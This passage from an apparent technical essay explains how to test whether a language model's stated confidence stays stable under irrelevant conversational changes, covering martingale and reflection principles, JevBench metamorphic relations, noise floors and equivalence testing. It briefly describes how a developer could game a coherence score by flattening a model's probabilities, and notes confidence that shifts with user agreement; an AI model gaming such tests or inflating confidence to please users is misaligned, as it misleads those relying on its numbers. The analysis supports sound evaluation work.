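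Fisher also discusses a basketball player described as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. People rate him higher under the first description. Some of them may take each figure to mean "at least." A player who made at least 40% could be better than one who missed at least 60%, so for those people the descriptions aren't equivalent.

A tester who rewords the canal question runs the same risk. "When did the canal open?" may refer to the ceremony or the first commercial traffic, and "When was it finished?" may refer to neither. The tester could show the model both wordings and ask whether they mean the same thing. Fisher gives a reason for caution about a similar check on people. Seeing two descriptions side by side may change how someone interprets each, so the verdict doesn't necessarily apply to a person who saw only one.

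The problem is more drastic when the model changes its answer. Suppose it gives 1893 at 70% before the coffee and 1892 at 85% afterwards. The two figures needn't match, but they still conflict, because the canal opened in only one year and 85% for 1892 leaves at most 15% for 1893.

When an irrelevant change to a conversation lowers a model's stated confidence, the drop may be justified if the model's answers also got worse. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, questions accompanied by a passage that belonged to a different question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was 85.1% with no passage and 71.4% with the irrelevant one. But the model answered afresh each time, and its accuracy fell by almost the same amount, from 67% to 53%. The irrelevant passage made the answers worse, so the lower confidence in them was not a fault.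 GPT-4o's confidence fell by 6.4 points and its accuracy by 3 points, so its confidence may have fallen more than the worse answers justified. Measuring any such excess would require holding the answer fixed.

### What must still hold on average

If the model can think further before the second request, its two confidence figures can reasonably differ, even when the tester has fixed the answer and its meaning and the added message carries no evidence. A weaker requirement still applies in this case. Nobody should be able to predict, from what was available at the first request, which way the figure will move on average.

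This follows from the law of total expectation. Let X be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let I₀ be the information behind the first estimate, and I₁ the information behind the second, which includes I₀ and whatever further thought has turned up. The estimates are p₀ = E[X | I₀] and p₁ = E[X | I₁], where E[…] is an expected value. The law states that averaging the better-informed estimates gives back the less-informed one:

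E[p₁ | I₀] = E[ E[X | I₁] | I₀ ] = E[X | I₀] = p₀

For example, further thought might raise a confidence of 70% to 85% with probability 0.7 and lower it to 35% with probability 0.3. The average is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 35 = 70, as it should be. Rises are more than twice as common as falls here, so a tester who counted rises and falls without averaging their sizes would wrongly suspect a bias.

A sequence of estimates with this property is a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the idea to a model that answers a question repeatedly while seeing its own earlier answers. Those answers add no outside information, so the model's belief shouldn't shift systematically as they accumulate.

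The derivation treats the result of further thought as new information, but ordinary probability theory assumes a logically omniscient reasoner, who would have had that result from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues address this problem with a theory for reasoners who need time to work things out. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as share prices, where a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner meets their criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the price of some recognizable kind of statement reliably rose as the reasoner thought, a trader could profit by buying early and selling late.

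*Logical Induction* (2016) gives the full theory and proves a theorem called "No Expected Net Update." In the long run, the current probability of the kind of reasoner it describes matches that reasoner's own expectation of its later probability, even when nothing happens in between except more thinking. The guarantee is asymptotic, and the authors concede that convergence may be slow, so it doesn't tell us how far a model may drift on one question over a short time. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the later probabilities are accurate. A reasoner at 50% could expect to end at 0% whenever the claim is true and at 100% whenever it is false, in which case its average movement would be zero but every final estimate would be as wrong as possible.

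### The reflection principle and its exceptions

Philosophers know a closely related requirement as the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Cr₀(A) is a person's credence, or degree of belief, in A now, and Cr₁(A) is her credence in A later. If she learned only that she would be 85% sure of A tomorrow, she should be 85% sure of it today. Averaging over her possible later credences shows that her current credence should equal the expected value of her later credence.

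The principle has well-known exceptions. In one, a person about to take a drug that makes people 99% certain they can fly by flapping their arms shouldn't become 99% certain in advance. In another, someone eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti for one dinner in ten. Her later credence that she ate it will be 10%, but she should be nearly sure while the plate is in front of her. In a third, a magician named Persi has a 90% chance of knowing how a coin landed and is eloquent enough to convince anyone completely. If he reports heads, the right credence is 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus the 5% chance that he is guessing and happens to be right.

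Briggs argues that the principle holds for a person who is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. For everyone else, Briggs subtracts a correction, the amount by which the later credence can be expected to exceed what the evidence supports. For Persi's listener the correction is 5 points, which lowers 100% to 95%. Van Fraassen had defended the original principle by showing that anyone who violates it will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. Briggs replies that a person may accept such bets only because she suspects that she will make errors in the future, and that this self-doubt isn't incoherence. Spohn (2023) proposes a more general principle that also covers forgetting.

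A model that could foresee a persuasive user talking it into 99% confidence shouldn't start at 99%, so its lower first figure isn't a mistake. The later 99% is still a failure, even if the rise was predictable, because it goes beyond the evidence. Forgetting is a different kind of exception because the later figure may be reasonable. If the software behind a long conversation discards old messages, the model may have lost the document on which it based its first estimate, and it should then be less confident. The tester therefore has to make sure that the original evidence is still in the model's input when the second request arrives.

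### Measuring predictable movement

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting position predicts where its reasoning will take it. They fitted a straight line to many problems at once:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief + error

The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. Across six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.103 on claims from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. With that slope, a belief that starts at 80% rises by about four points more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 40%. Forecasts tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero.

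A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned each of these beliefs a number, so they weren't stated confidence. The slope, β₁, also doesn't detect the simplest kind of drift. If every belief rose by five points, β₁ would be 0 and β₀ would be 0.05, but the requirement is that both be zero.

Random variation in the reported number causes a different problem. Suppose a model's underlying confidence is steady at 70%, but each report comes out as 65% or 75% at random. After a report of 75%, the next is five points lower on average, and after 65% it is five points higher. The first report therefore predicts the change even though the underlying confidence stays the same. This would lower He and colleagues' score, so it can't explain their positive values, but it could hide a real tendency or create a negative one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical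 domains* (2026) addresses the problem by using the belief reported one round earlier as an instrumental variable. The random error in that earlier report is unrelated to the error in the current one, so it can help separate real movement from noise.

### Whether there is a belief to keep stable

One might object that a language model has no belief that could stay the same or change. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, partly because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. On a strong version of this view, the 70% and the 85% after the coffee are just what the model produces in each context, with no underlying belief that was revised.

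Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that asking a model for its confidence is a reliable way to learn its credence. A model generates its report by random sampling, so a single pair of reports, such as 70% and 85%, could come from the same credence.

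More recent evidence suggests that capable models have something stable enough to call a belief. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked a model 16 questions, some about the probability and others about what to do or which bets to take. They inferred a single number from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of replies in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Directly stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred number, especially in the stronger models.

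That is decent evidence of coherence across different questions about the same case. It doesn't establish that the inferred number stays the same as a conversation grows longer, which the coffee test checks.

The case for the invariance requirement doesn't depend on whether the model believes anything, because a change in its stated confidence can lead a user to a worse decision either way. Suppose printing a wrong date is five times as bad for a writer as having to check it. If p is the chance that the date is right, and checking counts as a loss of 1, printing it unchecked has an expected loss of 5 × (1 − p), so she should check whenever p is below 80%. Suppose also that 70% of answers like this one are right, which makes the expected loss from printing unchecked 1.5. If a remark about coffee raises the stated figure to 85%, she skips the check and is worse off by 0.5 on average.

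Keeling and Street acknowledge that calibrated probabilities can be useful whether or not they reflect credences, although they think researchers usually mean to measure something real. The practical argument gives the writer a reason to distrust a number that changes in response to irrelevant remarks, but it doesn't justify saying that the model changed its mind.

### Which changes should leave confidence alone

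The table below applies the criterion to seven common changes, assuming that the answer is fixed and the original evidence is still available. Where the model can think further between requests, "justified" means only that there should be no average drift. "Unjustified" means that there is good reason for confidence to change, so the tester should use a directional relation instead. The verdict on reordering depends on whether the items are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order, both if the answer is right and if it is wrong. Paraphrased copies are harder to judge than exact ones because two independent witnesses would also use different words.

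| Change | Is invariance justified? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Conditional | Same claim, and the choice of words gives no hint |
| Neutral turns | Justified | Content and timing unrelated to whether the answer is right |
| Reordering | Conditional | The items are exchangeable |
| Exact copies | Justified | Clearly a copy, not a second report |
| Paraphrased copies | Conditional | The model can tell that both versions have one source |
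| User doubt | Unjustified | Unless doubt is known to be as likely after right answers as after wrong ones |
| User agreement | Unjustified | Unless the user is known to agree with everything |

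## Building and scoring a test

To turn one of these verdicts into a test, the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure and how much of it could be due to chance. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) offers a formal model for the first decision. It tests small models that answer predefined questions about a text, such as whether a customer wants a refund or which team should handle the message, and that return a probability for every allowed answer. Each test keeps the text the same and changes only the questions about it.

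### Relation, violation and tolerance

Feng builds a metamorphic relation from an applicability condition, a transformation and a law. The applicability condition defines when the relation makes sense, the transformation turns the source question into one or more related questions, and the law is the relationship that the resulting probabilities must satisfy. In the canal test, the condition is that the answer is still 1893 and the original evidence is still in the conversation. The transformation adds the remark about coffee, and the law is that the two confidences are equal.

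A law can take three forms, and each has its own measure of violation. If two probability distributions P and Q should be equal, the measure is the total variation distance, where the sum runs over all possible answers y:

½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

If the probabilities should stay the same, the violation is half the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose a model gives three teams probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and then 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14 when the same teams appear in another order. The violation is half of 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08. If the probabilities should satisfy an equation, the violation is the absolute deviation from it. A model that gives 0.80 to "the customer asks for a refund" and 0.25 to the opposite has a total of 1.05 instead of 1, so the violation is 0.05. If one probability should not exceed another, the violation is only the excess. A model might give 0.60 to a feature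 failing and 0.66 to the feature failing after the customer changed a setting. The second can't be more probable than the first, so the violation is 0.06.

A test passes if the violation is at most 0.05, so of these three only the refund question passes. Stated confidence covers only two outcomes, right and wrong, so the total variation distance is the difference between the two confidence figures. The canal example has a violation of 0.15, three times the tolerance. A directional test uses the one-sided form. If new evidence should raise confidence by at least five points, the violation is the amount by which the increase falls short of five points.

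The tolerance of 0.05 is a convention. Feng rescored the results at other tolerances and found that the ranking of models hardly changed between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.2, one model rose 15 places because two thirds of its violations lay between 0.05 and 0.2. If testers publish the size of every violation as well as the pass rate, readers can apply their own tolerance.

### A high score for ignoring the question

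JevBench has 50 relations and 240 synthetic cases from 12 settings, such as customer support and logistics. Applying each relation to each case gives 12,000 tests, and Feng reports results for 21 openly released models on a fixed subset of 1,200. Overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. Nineteen of the models gave the same answer whatever other questions were in the same request. The models did far worse on negation. When Feng negated a question with a fixed template, such as asking whether yes would be the wrong reply to it, the probabilities of yes for the two versions added up to 1, within the tolerance, in only 7% of tests. In 87% of the failures, both probabilities were above 0.5 or both were below it.

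Feng also scored a program that ignores its input and gives every allowed answer the same probability. It scored 89.4, higher than any of the models, but its accuracy was 39.8%, no better than guessing. The overall score is the average of the scores for five groups of relations. The program scored 100 in four of them because its output doesn't change when the wording does. In the fifth it passed 8 of 17 relations, for a score of 47.1. It passed every negation test because its two probabilities of ½ sum to 1, but it failed when two of four options were merged because it gave the merged option a probability of ⅓ instead of ½.

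A developer could exploit this. Flattening a model's probabilities toward equality moves its coherence score toward 89.4 but doesn't change its most probable answer, so its accuracy stays the same. Excessive flattening would show up in the Brier score, which was 0.602 for the program and between 0.145 and 0.541 for the models. Feng therefore recommends reading coherence alongside accuracy and the Brier score.

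For stated confidence, the equivalent is a model that always reports 95%. Like the model that always reports 60%, it passes every invariance test. If the correct answers aren't available, only a directional test can detect this failure.

### From questions to conversations

JevBench varies the questions and the batch they arrive in, but it includes no dialogue between a user and the model. Feng also did not test general-purpose chat models. A conversational test needs several additions.

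The first is a fixed answer. If the model answers again in the follow-up, its confidence may change only because it is rating a different answer. Kumaran avoided this by collecting the answer in one call, then showing the model the question and its own answer in a separate call and asking how likely that answer was to be correct. For models that reason before answering, the second call could also include the reasoning. A tester can do the same in both the original and the follow-up, provided that the reasoning is included in both or neither. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) used a related control in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*. To test whether a new confidence score beat agreement among samples because it judged answers better or because it chose different ones, they compared the two on the answer that agreement had chosen, and the new score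 still did better.

JevBench can send every model identical requests because its transformations never depend on a model's output. In a conversational test, the tester must either keep each model's own answer, so that the tests differ between models, or fix one answer for all of them, which some would not have given.

The second addition is a separate branch for each request. The tester copies the conversation just after the model has answered 1893. In one copy the writer asks for the confidence immediately, and in the other she mentions coffee and then asks. The second copy doesn't contain the earlier 70%, so the model can't repeat it. She asks only once in each copy, so there is no repeated request that could suggest doubt.

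OpenThai-SystemOne, one of the two models that failed JevBench's batch tests, reads all the questions in a request as one sequence, so each answer depends on the questions before it. When the same question appeared twice in a request, a third of the tests failed. Chat models also read a conversation as one sequence, but that doesn't establish how strongly an earlier request affects them. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that removing the request for confidence left accuracy on eight tasks unchanged. Removing it modestly altered the internal probabilities of base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but produced no significant change in instruction-tuned ones. This check used single questions, so it doesn't cover a confidence number that stays in the context for the rest of a dialogue. *Last Step Matters*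 (2026) tests multi-step agents, comparing confidence given inside a tool call, in the text before it and in a separate call, and finds the same general trend with all three.

Some replies will contain no usable number, so the tester should decide how to handle them before the test begins. If a model tends to refuse when it is unsure, dropping the refusals makes it look steadier than it is. Feng scored a relation only if the model gave valid answers to at least 95% of the tests planned for it. Karmakar and Chatterjee left a prompt wording out of their averages if fewer than 80% of the replies had a readable confidence figure. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, retried a failed reply once. If the second attempt also failed, he checked whether his conclusion would hold with the missing figure replaced by 0 or 100, whichever was less favorable to it.

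### Adding evidence that should move the number

Jhang's experiment is a good model for the directional half of a test. He took 240 pairs of an image caption and a statement about the scene, each with one sentence that people had written to make the statement more likely and one to make it less likely. In separate calls, models gave a probability for the statement with the caption alone and with each sentence added. His measure of movement averages the rise after the strengthening sentence and the fall after the weakening one. If p₀ is the starting probability and p₊ and p₋ are the two later ones, that is

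½ × [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½ × (p₊ − p₋)

The starting figure cancels, so random variation in it has no effect on the result.

Across 15 model set-ups, the average movement in the expected direction ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, which saw 120 of the pairs, strengthening sentences raised the probability by 25.9 points on average and weakening ones lowered it by 24.7. The model's probability moved in the expected direction for 83% of the sentences and in the opposite direction for 9%. Some of those reversals may be reasonable, because when Jhang judged 20 similar sentences without seeing their labels, he disagreed with three of the labels. The labels also give only a direction, so they can't be used to judge whether 25 points was too much or too little.

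Introducing the same evidence with "Someone said that" reduced the movement in most set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 points in the 13 where the reduction was statistically significant. A friend's recollection of 1893 is therefore a weaker directional test than a photograph of a dated plaque at the canal.

In the canal test, the tester can add a third branch in which the writer describes the plaque, and compare it with the coffee branch instead of the original. The coffee message then serves as a placebo, since both branches have an extra message but only one contains evidence. A model fails this comparison if it always gives 95% confidence or if it adds fifteen points after any message. Xia and colleagues apply a similar principle to single answers, testing whether confidence is robust to prompt wording, stable across equivalent answers, and sensitive to answers that differ in meaning.

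### One item, scored

Suppose the tester runs the original conversation three times and the coffee version three times, always with 1893 as the answer, and gets these hypothetical figures:

| Arm | Stated confidence | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80, 85, 75 | 80 |
| Follow-up | 90, 85, 95 | 90 |

The signed drift is the difference between the averages, +10 points. It is the best estimate of how far, and in which direction, the coffee remark moved confidence in this answer. Averaging the drift over many questions can show whether such remarks inflate confidence in general, but it can miss shifts in confidence on individual questions, because a second question that went from 90 to 80 would bring the average to zero.

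To prevent this canceling, the tester can take the absolute difference between each original run and each follow-up run. The nine differences average 10. But random variation in the reports is enough to make this average positive, so the tester can conclude little from it without knowing how large that variation is.

Within the original arm, the three pairs of runs differ by 5, 5 and 10 points, which gives an average noise floor of 6.7. The follow-up arm happens to give the same figure. If the coffee had no effect, we would expect differences between the arms to average about 6.7 too. The observed 10 is higher, which is some evidence of an effect. Subtracting 6.7 from 10 would understate that effect, because absolute differences caused by noise and by a real shift don't simply add up.

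Squares do add up, which allows a better estimate. The sample variance within each arm is 25, so the variance of a three-run average is a third of that, 8.3. Subtracting this once for each arm from the squared drift gives a corrected square of 100 − 8.3 − 8.3 = 83.3, and its root is 9.1 points. For one question this estimate is very rough, and the corrected square can be negative. If the tester averages the corrected squares over many questions before taking the root, random variation doesn't inflate the resulting typical shift, and shifts in opposite directions don't cancel.

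Three runs per arm can't settle the matter for a single question. There are 20 ways to divide these six figures into two groups of three, and 4 of them produce averages at least ten points apart. A gap this large would therefore turn up a fifth of the time if the labels "original" and "follow-up" were assigned at random. The figures still look worrying for the guidebook writer, who prints anything above 80% without checking. The writer would have printed the date unchecked after one of the three original runs, compared with all three follow-up runs.

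### How much identical requests differ

Published figures for the variation between identical requests differ widely. Feng sent the same requests three times to 22 models running on his own machines and got identical answers every time. Of five models hosted by others, three were also perfectly repeatable and two varied by 0.002 and 0.010 on average. These models return probabilities directly. Chat models that write out a number vary more. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 several times per question to rate an answer from 0 to 100 after seeing their own reasoning. The standard deviation within a question averaged 1.1 points for Gemini on the exam MMLU-Pro and 12.7 points for Claude on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude's figure on MMLU-Pro was only 2.1, so the noise floor depends on the questions as well as the model.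 Some of the spread may come from differences in the reasoning the model was rating. In the first three set-ups Jhang tested, identical requests differed by 2.3 to 9.6 points on average.

If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, a standard deviation of 12.7 implies that the confidence stated in response to two identical requests differs by about 14 points on average, so a 15-point rise on one question after a remark about coffee would not be unusual.

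A model can give different replies to the same prompt even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of generation, is set to zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced model updates as causes. It also warns that some services store replies and return the stored copy when the same request arrives again, which makes a model look perfectly consistent. Because a model can change during an experiment, alternating original and follow-up runs is safer than finishing one set before starting the other.

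The noise floor and the effect also have to be on the same scale. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested how reliably three models call software tools, and concluded that harmless rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the same prompt. These ratios are inflated because they compare the standard deviation across individual tasks for rewording with the standard deviation of an average over 150 tasks for reruns, and averaging shrinks the rerun figure about twelvefold. Estimating the rerun figure for individual tasks from the reported correlations between runs gives ratios of roughly 1, 1.7 and 5. Rewording still matters for two of the three models, but much less than the paper concluded.

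Their data also show how averages can hide instability. Llama 3.3 70B solved 82% of the tasks under each of the four wordings, even though some tasks changed from success to failure and others from failure to success.

### Near the top of the scale

A tolerance in percentage points treats a move from 50% to 55% the same as a move from 94% to 99%. Both pass at a tolerance of 5 points, although the first changes the log-odds by 0.20 and the second by 1.84. The implied chance of error falls from 50% to 45% in the first case and from 6% to 1% in the second, so a reader who relies on the 99% is seriously misled if 94% was correct.

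Log-odds are infinite at 100%, a figure models often report. Testers usually replace 100% with a slightly lower figure, and their choice affects the result. A move from 99% to 100% counts as 0.70 if 100% becomes 99.5%, and as 2.31 if it becomes 99.9%. The guaranteed-profit measure that Paleka and colleagues use for forecasts, by contrast, stays finite unless one figure is 0% and the other 100%. It gives 0.0025 for the move from 50% to 55% and 0.022 for the move from 94% to 99%, so only the second exceeds their threshold of 0.01.

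No choice of scale helps if a model gives nearly all its answers a confidence between 95 and 100. Two reports in that range can't differ by more than five points, so they always pass an invariance test with a tolerance of 0.05, even though the model's underlying assessment may have shifted considerably. Jhang had the same problem with directional tests, because a probability already at 100% can't rise when supporting evidence arrives. When he asked for a single figure, between 25% and 42% of the replies from his first three set-ups were at most 5 or at least 95. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them cut this share to between 4% and 14%, but it also reduced the movement in response to real evidence, by 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 7.9 and 13.7 points for two smaller models.

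A simpler remedy is to use questions on which the model's confidence is mid-scale, and to include evidence against the answer as well as for it. The tester should choose those questions from preliminary runs and then discard the runs. Otherwise, a question selected only because one report happened to be low will tend to show a rise in the follow-up, even if nothing has changed. Reporting the share of confidence figures at 95 or above also helps readers judge how much room there was for a failure to appear.

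### Showing that confidence did not move

A statistically non-significant difference does not show that a change had no effect, though many studies draw that conclusion. A small or noisy experiment will rarely find a significant difference even when the effect is real. Suppose a tester measures the signed drift on 20 questions and gets an average of +1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 15 between questions. The 90% confidence interval runs from −4.3 to +7.3, so the result is consistent with no drift but also with a drift of seven points.

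In equivalence testing, the null hypothesis is that the average drift is large enough to matter. The tester picks a margin, the smallest average drift that would matter, and tries to reject two hypotheses: that the drift is at or above the margin, and that it is at or below minus the margin. This procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. The tester can reject both at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. With a margin of five points, the result from the 20 questions above is inconclusive. If 60 questions gave the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −1.7 to +4.7, and the tester could conclude that the average drift is smaller than five points.

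The margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point quality scale, because this is about a fifth of a standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five points, because the differences between the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48, and repeats the analysis with three and seven. Jhang also chose five points before his main runs, as the smallest movement that would count as meaningful. In all 15 of his set-ups, even the cautious end of the estimate was above five. A confidence test can use the same figure for both halves, with the interval for the coffee inside ±5 and the interval for the plaque entirely above 5.

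Picking the margin after seeing the results defeats the purpose of the test, since some margin will always be wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin that each of its results would satisfy, but only as a limit on the possible size of the effect. One of its comparisons satisfies a margin of 0.344 standard deviations even though the effect, estimated at 0.214, is clearly different from zero.

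How many questions a test needs depends mostly on how much the drift varies between them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about comparing a model with a compressed copy, where the requirement depends on how often the two disagree on individual items and not on how hard the items are. Repeating the runs helps only up to a point. Suppose that reports vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, that the true drift varies between questions by another 10, and that it averages zero. An 80% chance of establishing equivalence within five points then requires approximately:

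| Runs per arm | Questions | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 206 |
| 3 | 58 | 348 |
| 10 | 42 | 840 |

For the average drift, new questions are a better use of calls than new runs, although the tester needs at least two runs per arm to measure the noise floor. The analysis also can't count extra runs as extra questions. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) covers a system whose answers were almost identical over 30 calls, so it bases its confidence intervals on the 12 personas tested, not on the number of calls. The test needs more questions if the true average drift isn't zero. With three runs per arm, a true drift of two points raises the number needed from 58 to about 115.

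An equivalence test on the signed drift shows only that rises and falls in confidence balance. The tester therefore has to apply a second limit to the size of the shifts on individual questions, which was 9.1 points after noise correction in the worked example. The upper end of the confidence interval for that size has to be below the limit.

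## Rewording the question or the request for confidence

In her exchange about the Corinth Canal, the guidebook writer could reword the question, asking "In what year did the canal open?" instead of "When did the canal open?" She could reword the request for confidence, asking "What is the probability that 1893 is correct?" instead of "How sure are you?" Or she could reword the answer being judged, changing "1893" to "It opened in 1893". Each change tests a different invariance, though discussions of prompt sensitivity often group them together.

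| What the tester rewords | What has to stay fixed | What a shift in confidence would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The answer and the request for confidence | Confidence in a fact depends on how someone asks about it |
| The request for confidence | The question, the answer and the response scale | The figure depends partly on how the tester measures it |
| The answer | The question and the request for confidence | Confidence depends on the words of the answer as well as its meaning |

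Keeping the answer fixed is the hardest condition to meet. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that studies that change the prompt usually change the answer being scored too. Even small changes to a prompt can make answers much worse. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the task instruction away from a single-sentence input, the accuracy of five small models fell by 6 to 47 points, so lower confidence would have been justified.

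Rewording the task can also leave replies without a readable confidence figure. After one paraphrase of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable figure in fewer than 5% of replies on three of the five datasets, even though the request for confidence was unchanged. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a study of how stable models' answers are, combines several wordings of the instruction with 30 paraphrases of each question to estimate the separate effects of rewording the instruction and rewording the question.

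### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues define three properties of a confidence score that a tester can check without an answer key. Let f(y, x, t) be the score for answer y to question x under prompt t, from 0 to 1, and let ε be a tolerance. The score is robust if, for any two prompts t and t′ with the same meaning,

|f(y, x, t) − f(y, x, t′)| ≤ ε

It is stable if, for any two answers y and y′ with the same meaning,

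|f(y, x, t) − f(y′, x, t)| ≤ ε

It is sensitive if that difference is greater than ε whenever the two answers differ in meaning. Robustness and stability are invariance relations. Sensitivity requires a change but doesn't specify its direction.

The robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of a question's confidence scores across prompts, averaged over all questions. Stability is calculated the same way, but across sampled answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity compares the average gap in confidence between the most common answer and the least common one with the average gap among versions of the most common answer. If a model gives every "1893" a confidence of 0.80 and its one "1892" a confidence of 0.50, the sensitivity for that question is 0.30.

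The study covered 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all far behind current systems; those of known size have 7 to 123 billion parameters. It compared ten methods of estimating confidence: four based on token probabilities, four based on the model's internal states, a separate classifier that reads the question and answer, and stated confidence. The test questions came from four sets of short factual questions, 1,000 from each. The robustness test used ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question". The question never changed, so a high score doesn't show that confidence stays stable when the question is paraphrased.

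They also kept only the prompts that produced an answer equivalent to the default one, which were 64% to 88% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. That is the right comparison for an invariance test, but it leaves out cases where rewording changed the model's answer.

Nearly all the methods were robust and stable, but few were sensitive. For stated confidence, average robustness was 0.98 or 0.99 on every dataset, while sensitivity was between 0.03 and 0.08. When one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, the sensitivity of stated confidence rose only from 0.084 to 0.089, while that of P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its answer being true, rose from 0.231 to 0.347. On PopQA, the hardest dataset, stated confidence hardly changed, with a robustness of 0.98, but it was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.61.

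The researchers' simulation shows how calibration measures can miss this insensitivity. Each of 100,000 questions gets a difficulty d, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and each of ten answers to it is right with probability 1 − d. An estimator that ignores the answers reports 1 − d for all ten. It is almost perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers it scores at 70% are right. Its AUROC is 0.83, because most right answers come from easy questions, and its Brier score is a respectable 0.17. But if the answers to one question include both 1893 and 1892, the estimator gives both the same score, such as 70%, although they can't both be right. Its stability is 1.00 and its sensitivity is 0.00.

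Confidence can score high on both stability and sensitivity and still not be useful. For the question of what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama 70B gave 0% confidence to "Concave lens" and "Concave", which are both right, and 100% to "Convex", which is wrong. Its confidence still scored a perfect 1.00 on both measures. SAPLMA, a method that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the answer, was unstable on the same question. It scored "Concave lens" at 0.07 and "Concave" at 1.00.

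### What a score of 0.91 means for one answer

In a separate test, Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence in seven ways. Three versions asked for a probability from 0 to 1, 0 to 100%, or 0 to 10. Two asked for "confidence" or "certainty" instead. The last two offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", which the researchers converted to numbers between 0.02 and 0.95. Robustness was 0.913, compared with 0.986 when they reworded only the instruction for answering.

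The 0.986 is less impressive than it looks because the model's input barely changed in that test. The model received the same request for confidence after an equivalent answer.

A robustness of 0.913 means the standard deviation for one answer averages 0.087, or 8.7 points. For example, the seven requests might produce confidences of 65, 75, 75, 80, 85, 85 and 95%. Their standard deviation is 8.9 points, and two picked at random differ by about 11 points on average. The guidebook writer, who prints anything above 80% without checking, would print the date after three requests and check it after the other four.

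The score also limits how strict a tolerance the model could meet. If no two figures for an answer differ by more than ε, their standard deviation is at most ε/2, a maximum reached when half of them are at each end of the range. An average standard deviation of 8.7 points therefore means that the model exceeds any tolerance below 17.4 points on at least one question.

An average doesn't show how the variation is spread over the answers. The score would also be 0.913 if the stated confidence switched between 0 and 100% for about 18% of answers and never changed for the rest. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, for example, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings of the instruction, but stated 100% confidence under five of them and 0% under the other five.

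Some of the variation comes from converting phrases to numbers. "Almost Certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that chose the highest option all seven times would have five figures of 1 and two of 0.95, for a robustness of 0.977. Switching from numbers to phrases also disrupted the figures more than changing the numerical scale or the key word did, particularly in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

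Changing the numerical scale can also affect the results. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six main models and found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave better metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones after allowing for its accuracy, than the usual 0 to 100. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared asking for a decimal with asking for a percentage. All five of their main models remained overconfident, and the overconfidence changed by less than ten points in four of them. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of wording should keep the scale fixed.

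*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer to a multiple-choice question when it appeared to be their own than when the user supplied it. In the first case, the answer appeared as the model's reply and the user asked how confident it was in "your answer". In the second, the user gave the same answer along with the question. The higher confidence is hard to justify, because a user who proposes an answer may know something the model doesn't, while the model's own reply gives it no new information. The comparison changes both the apparent author and the wording ("your answer" or "the answer"), so it can't separate their effects.

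### High correlation and frequent threshold crossings

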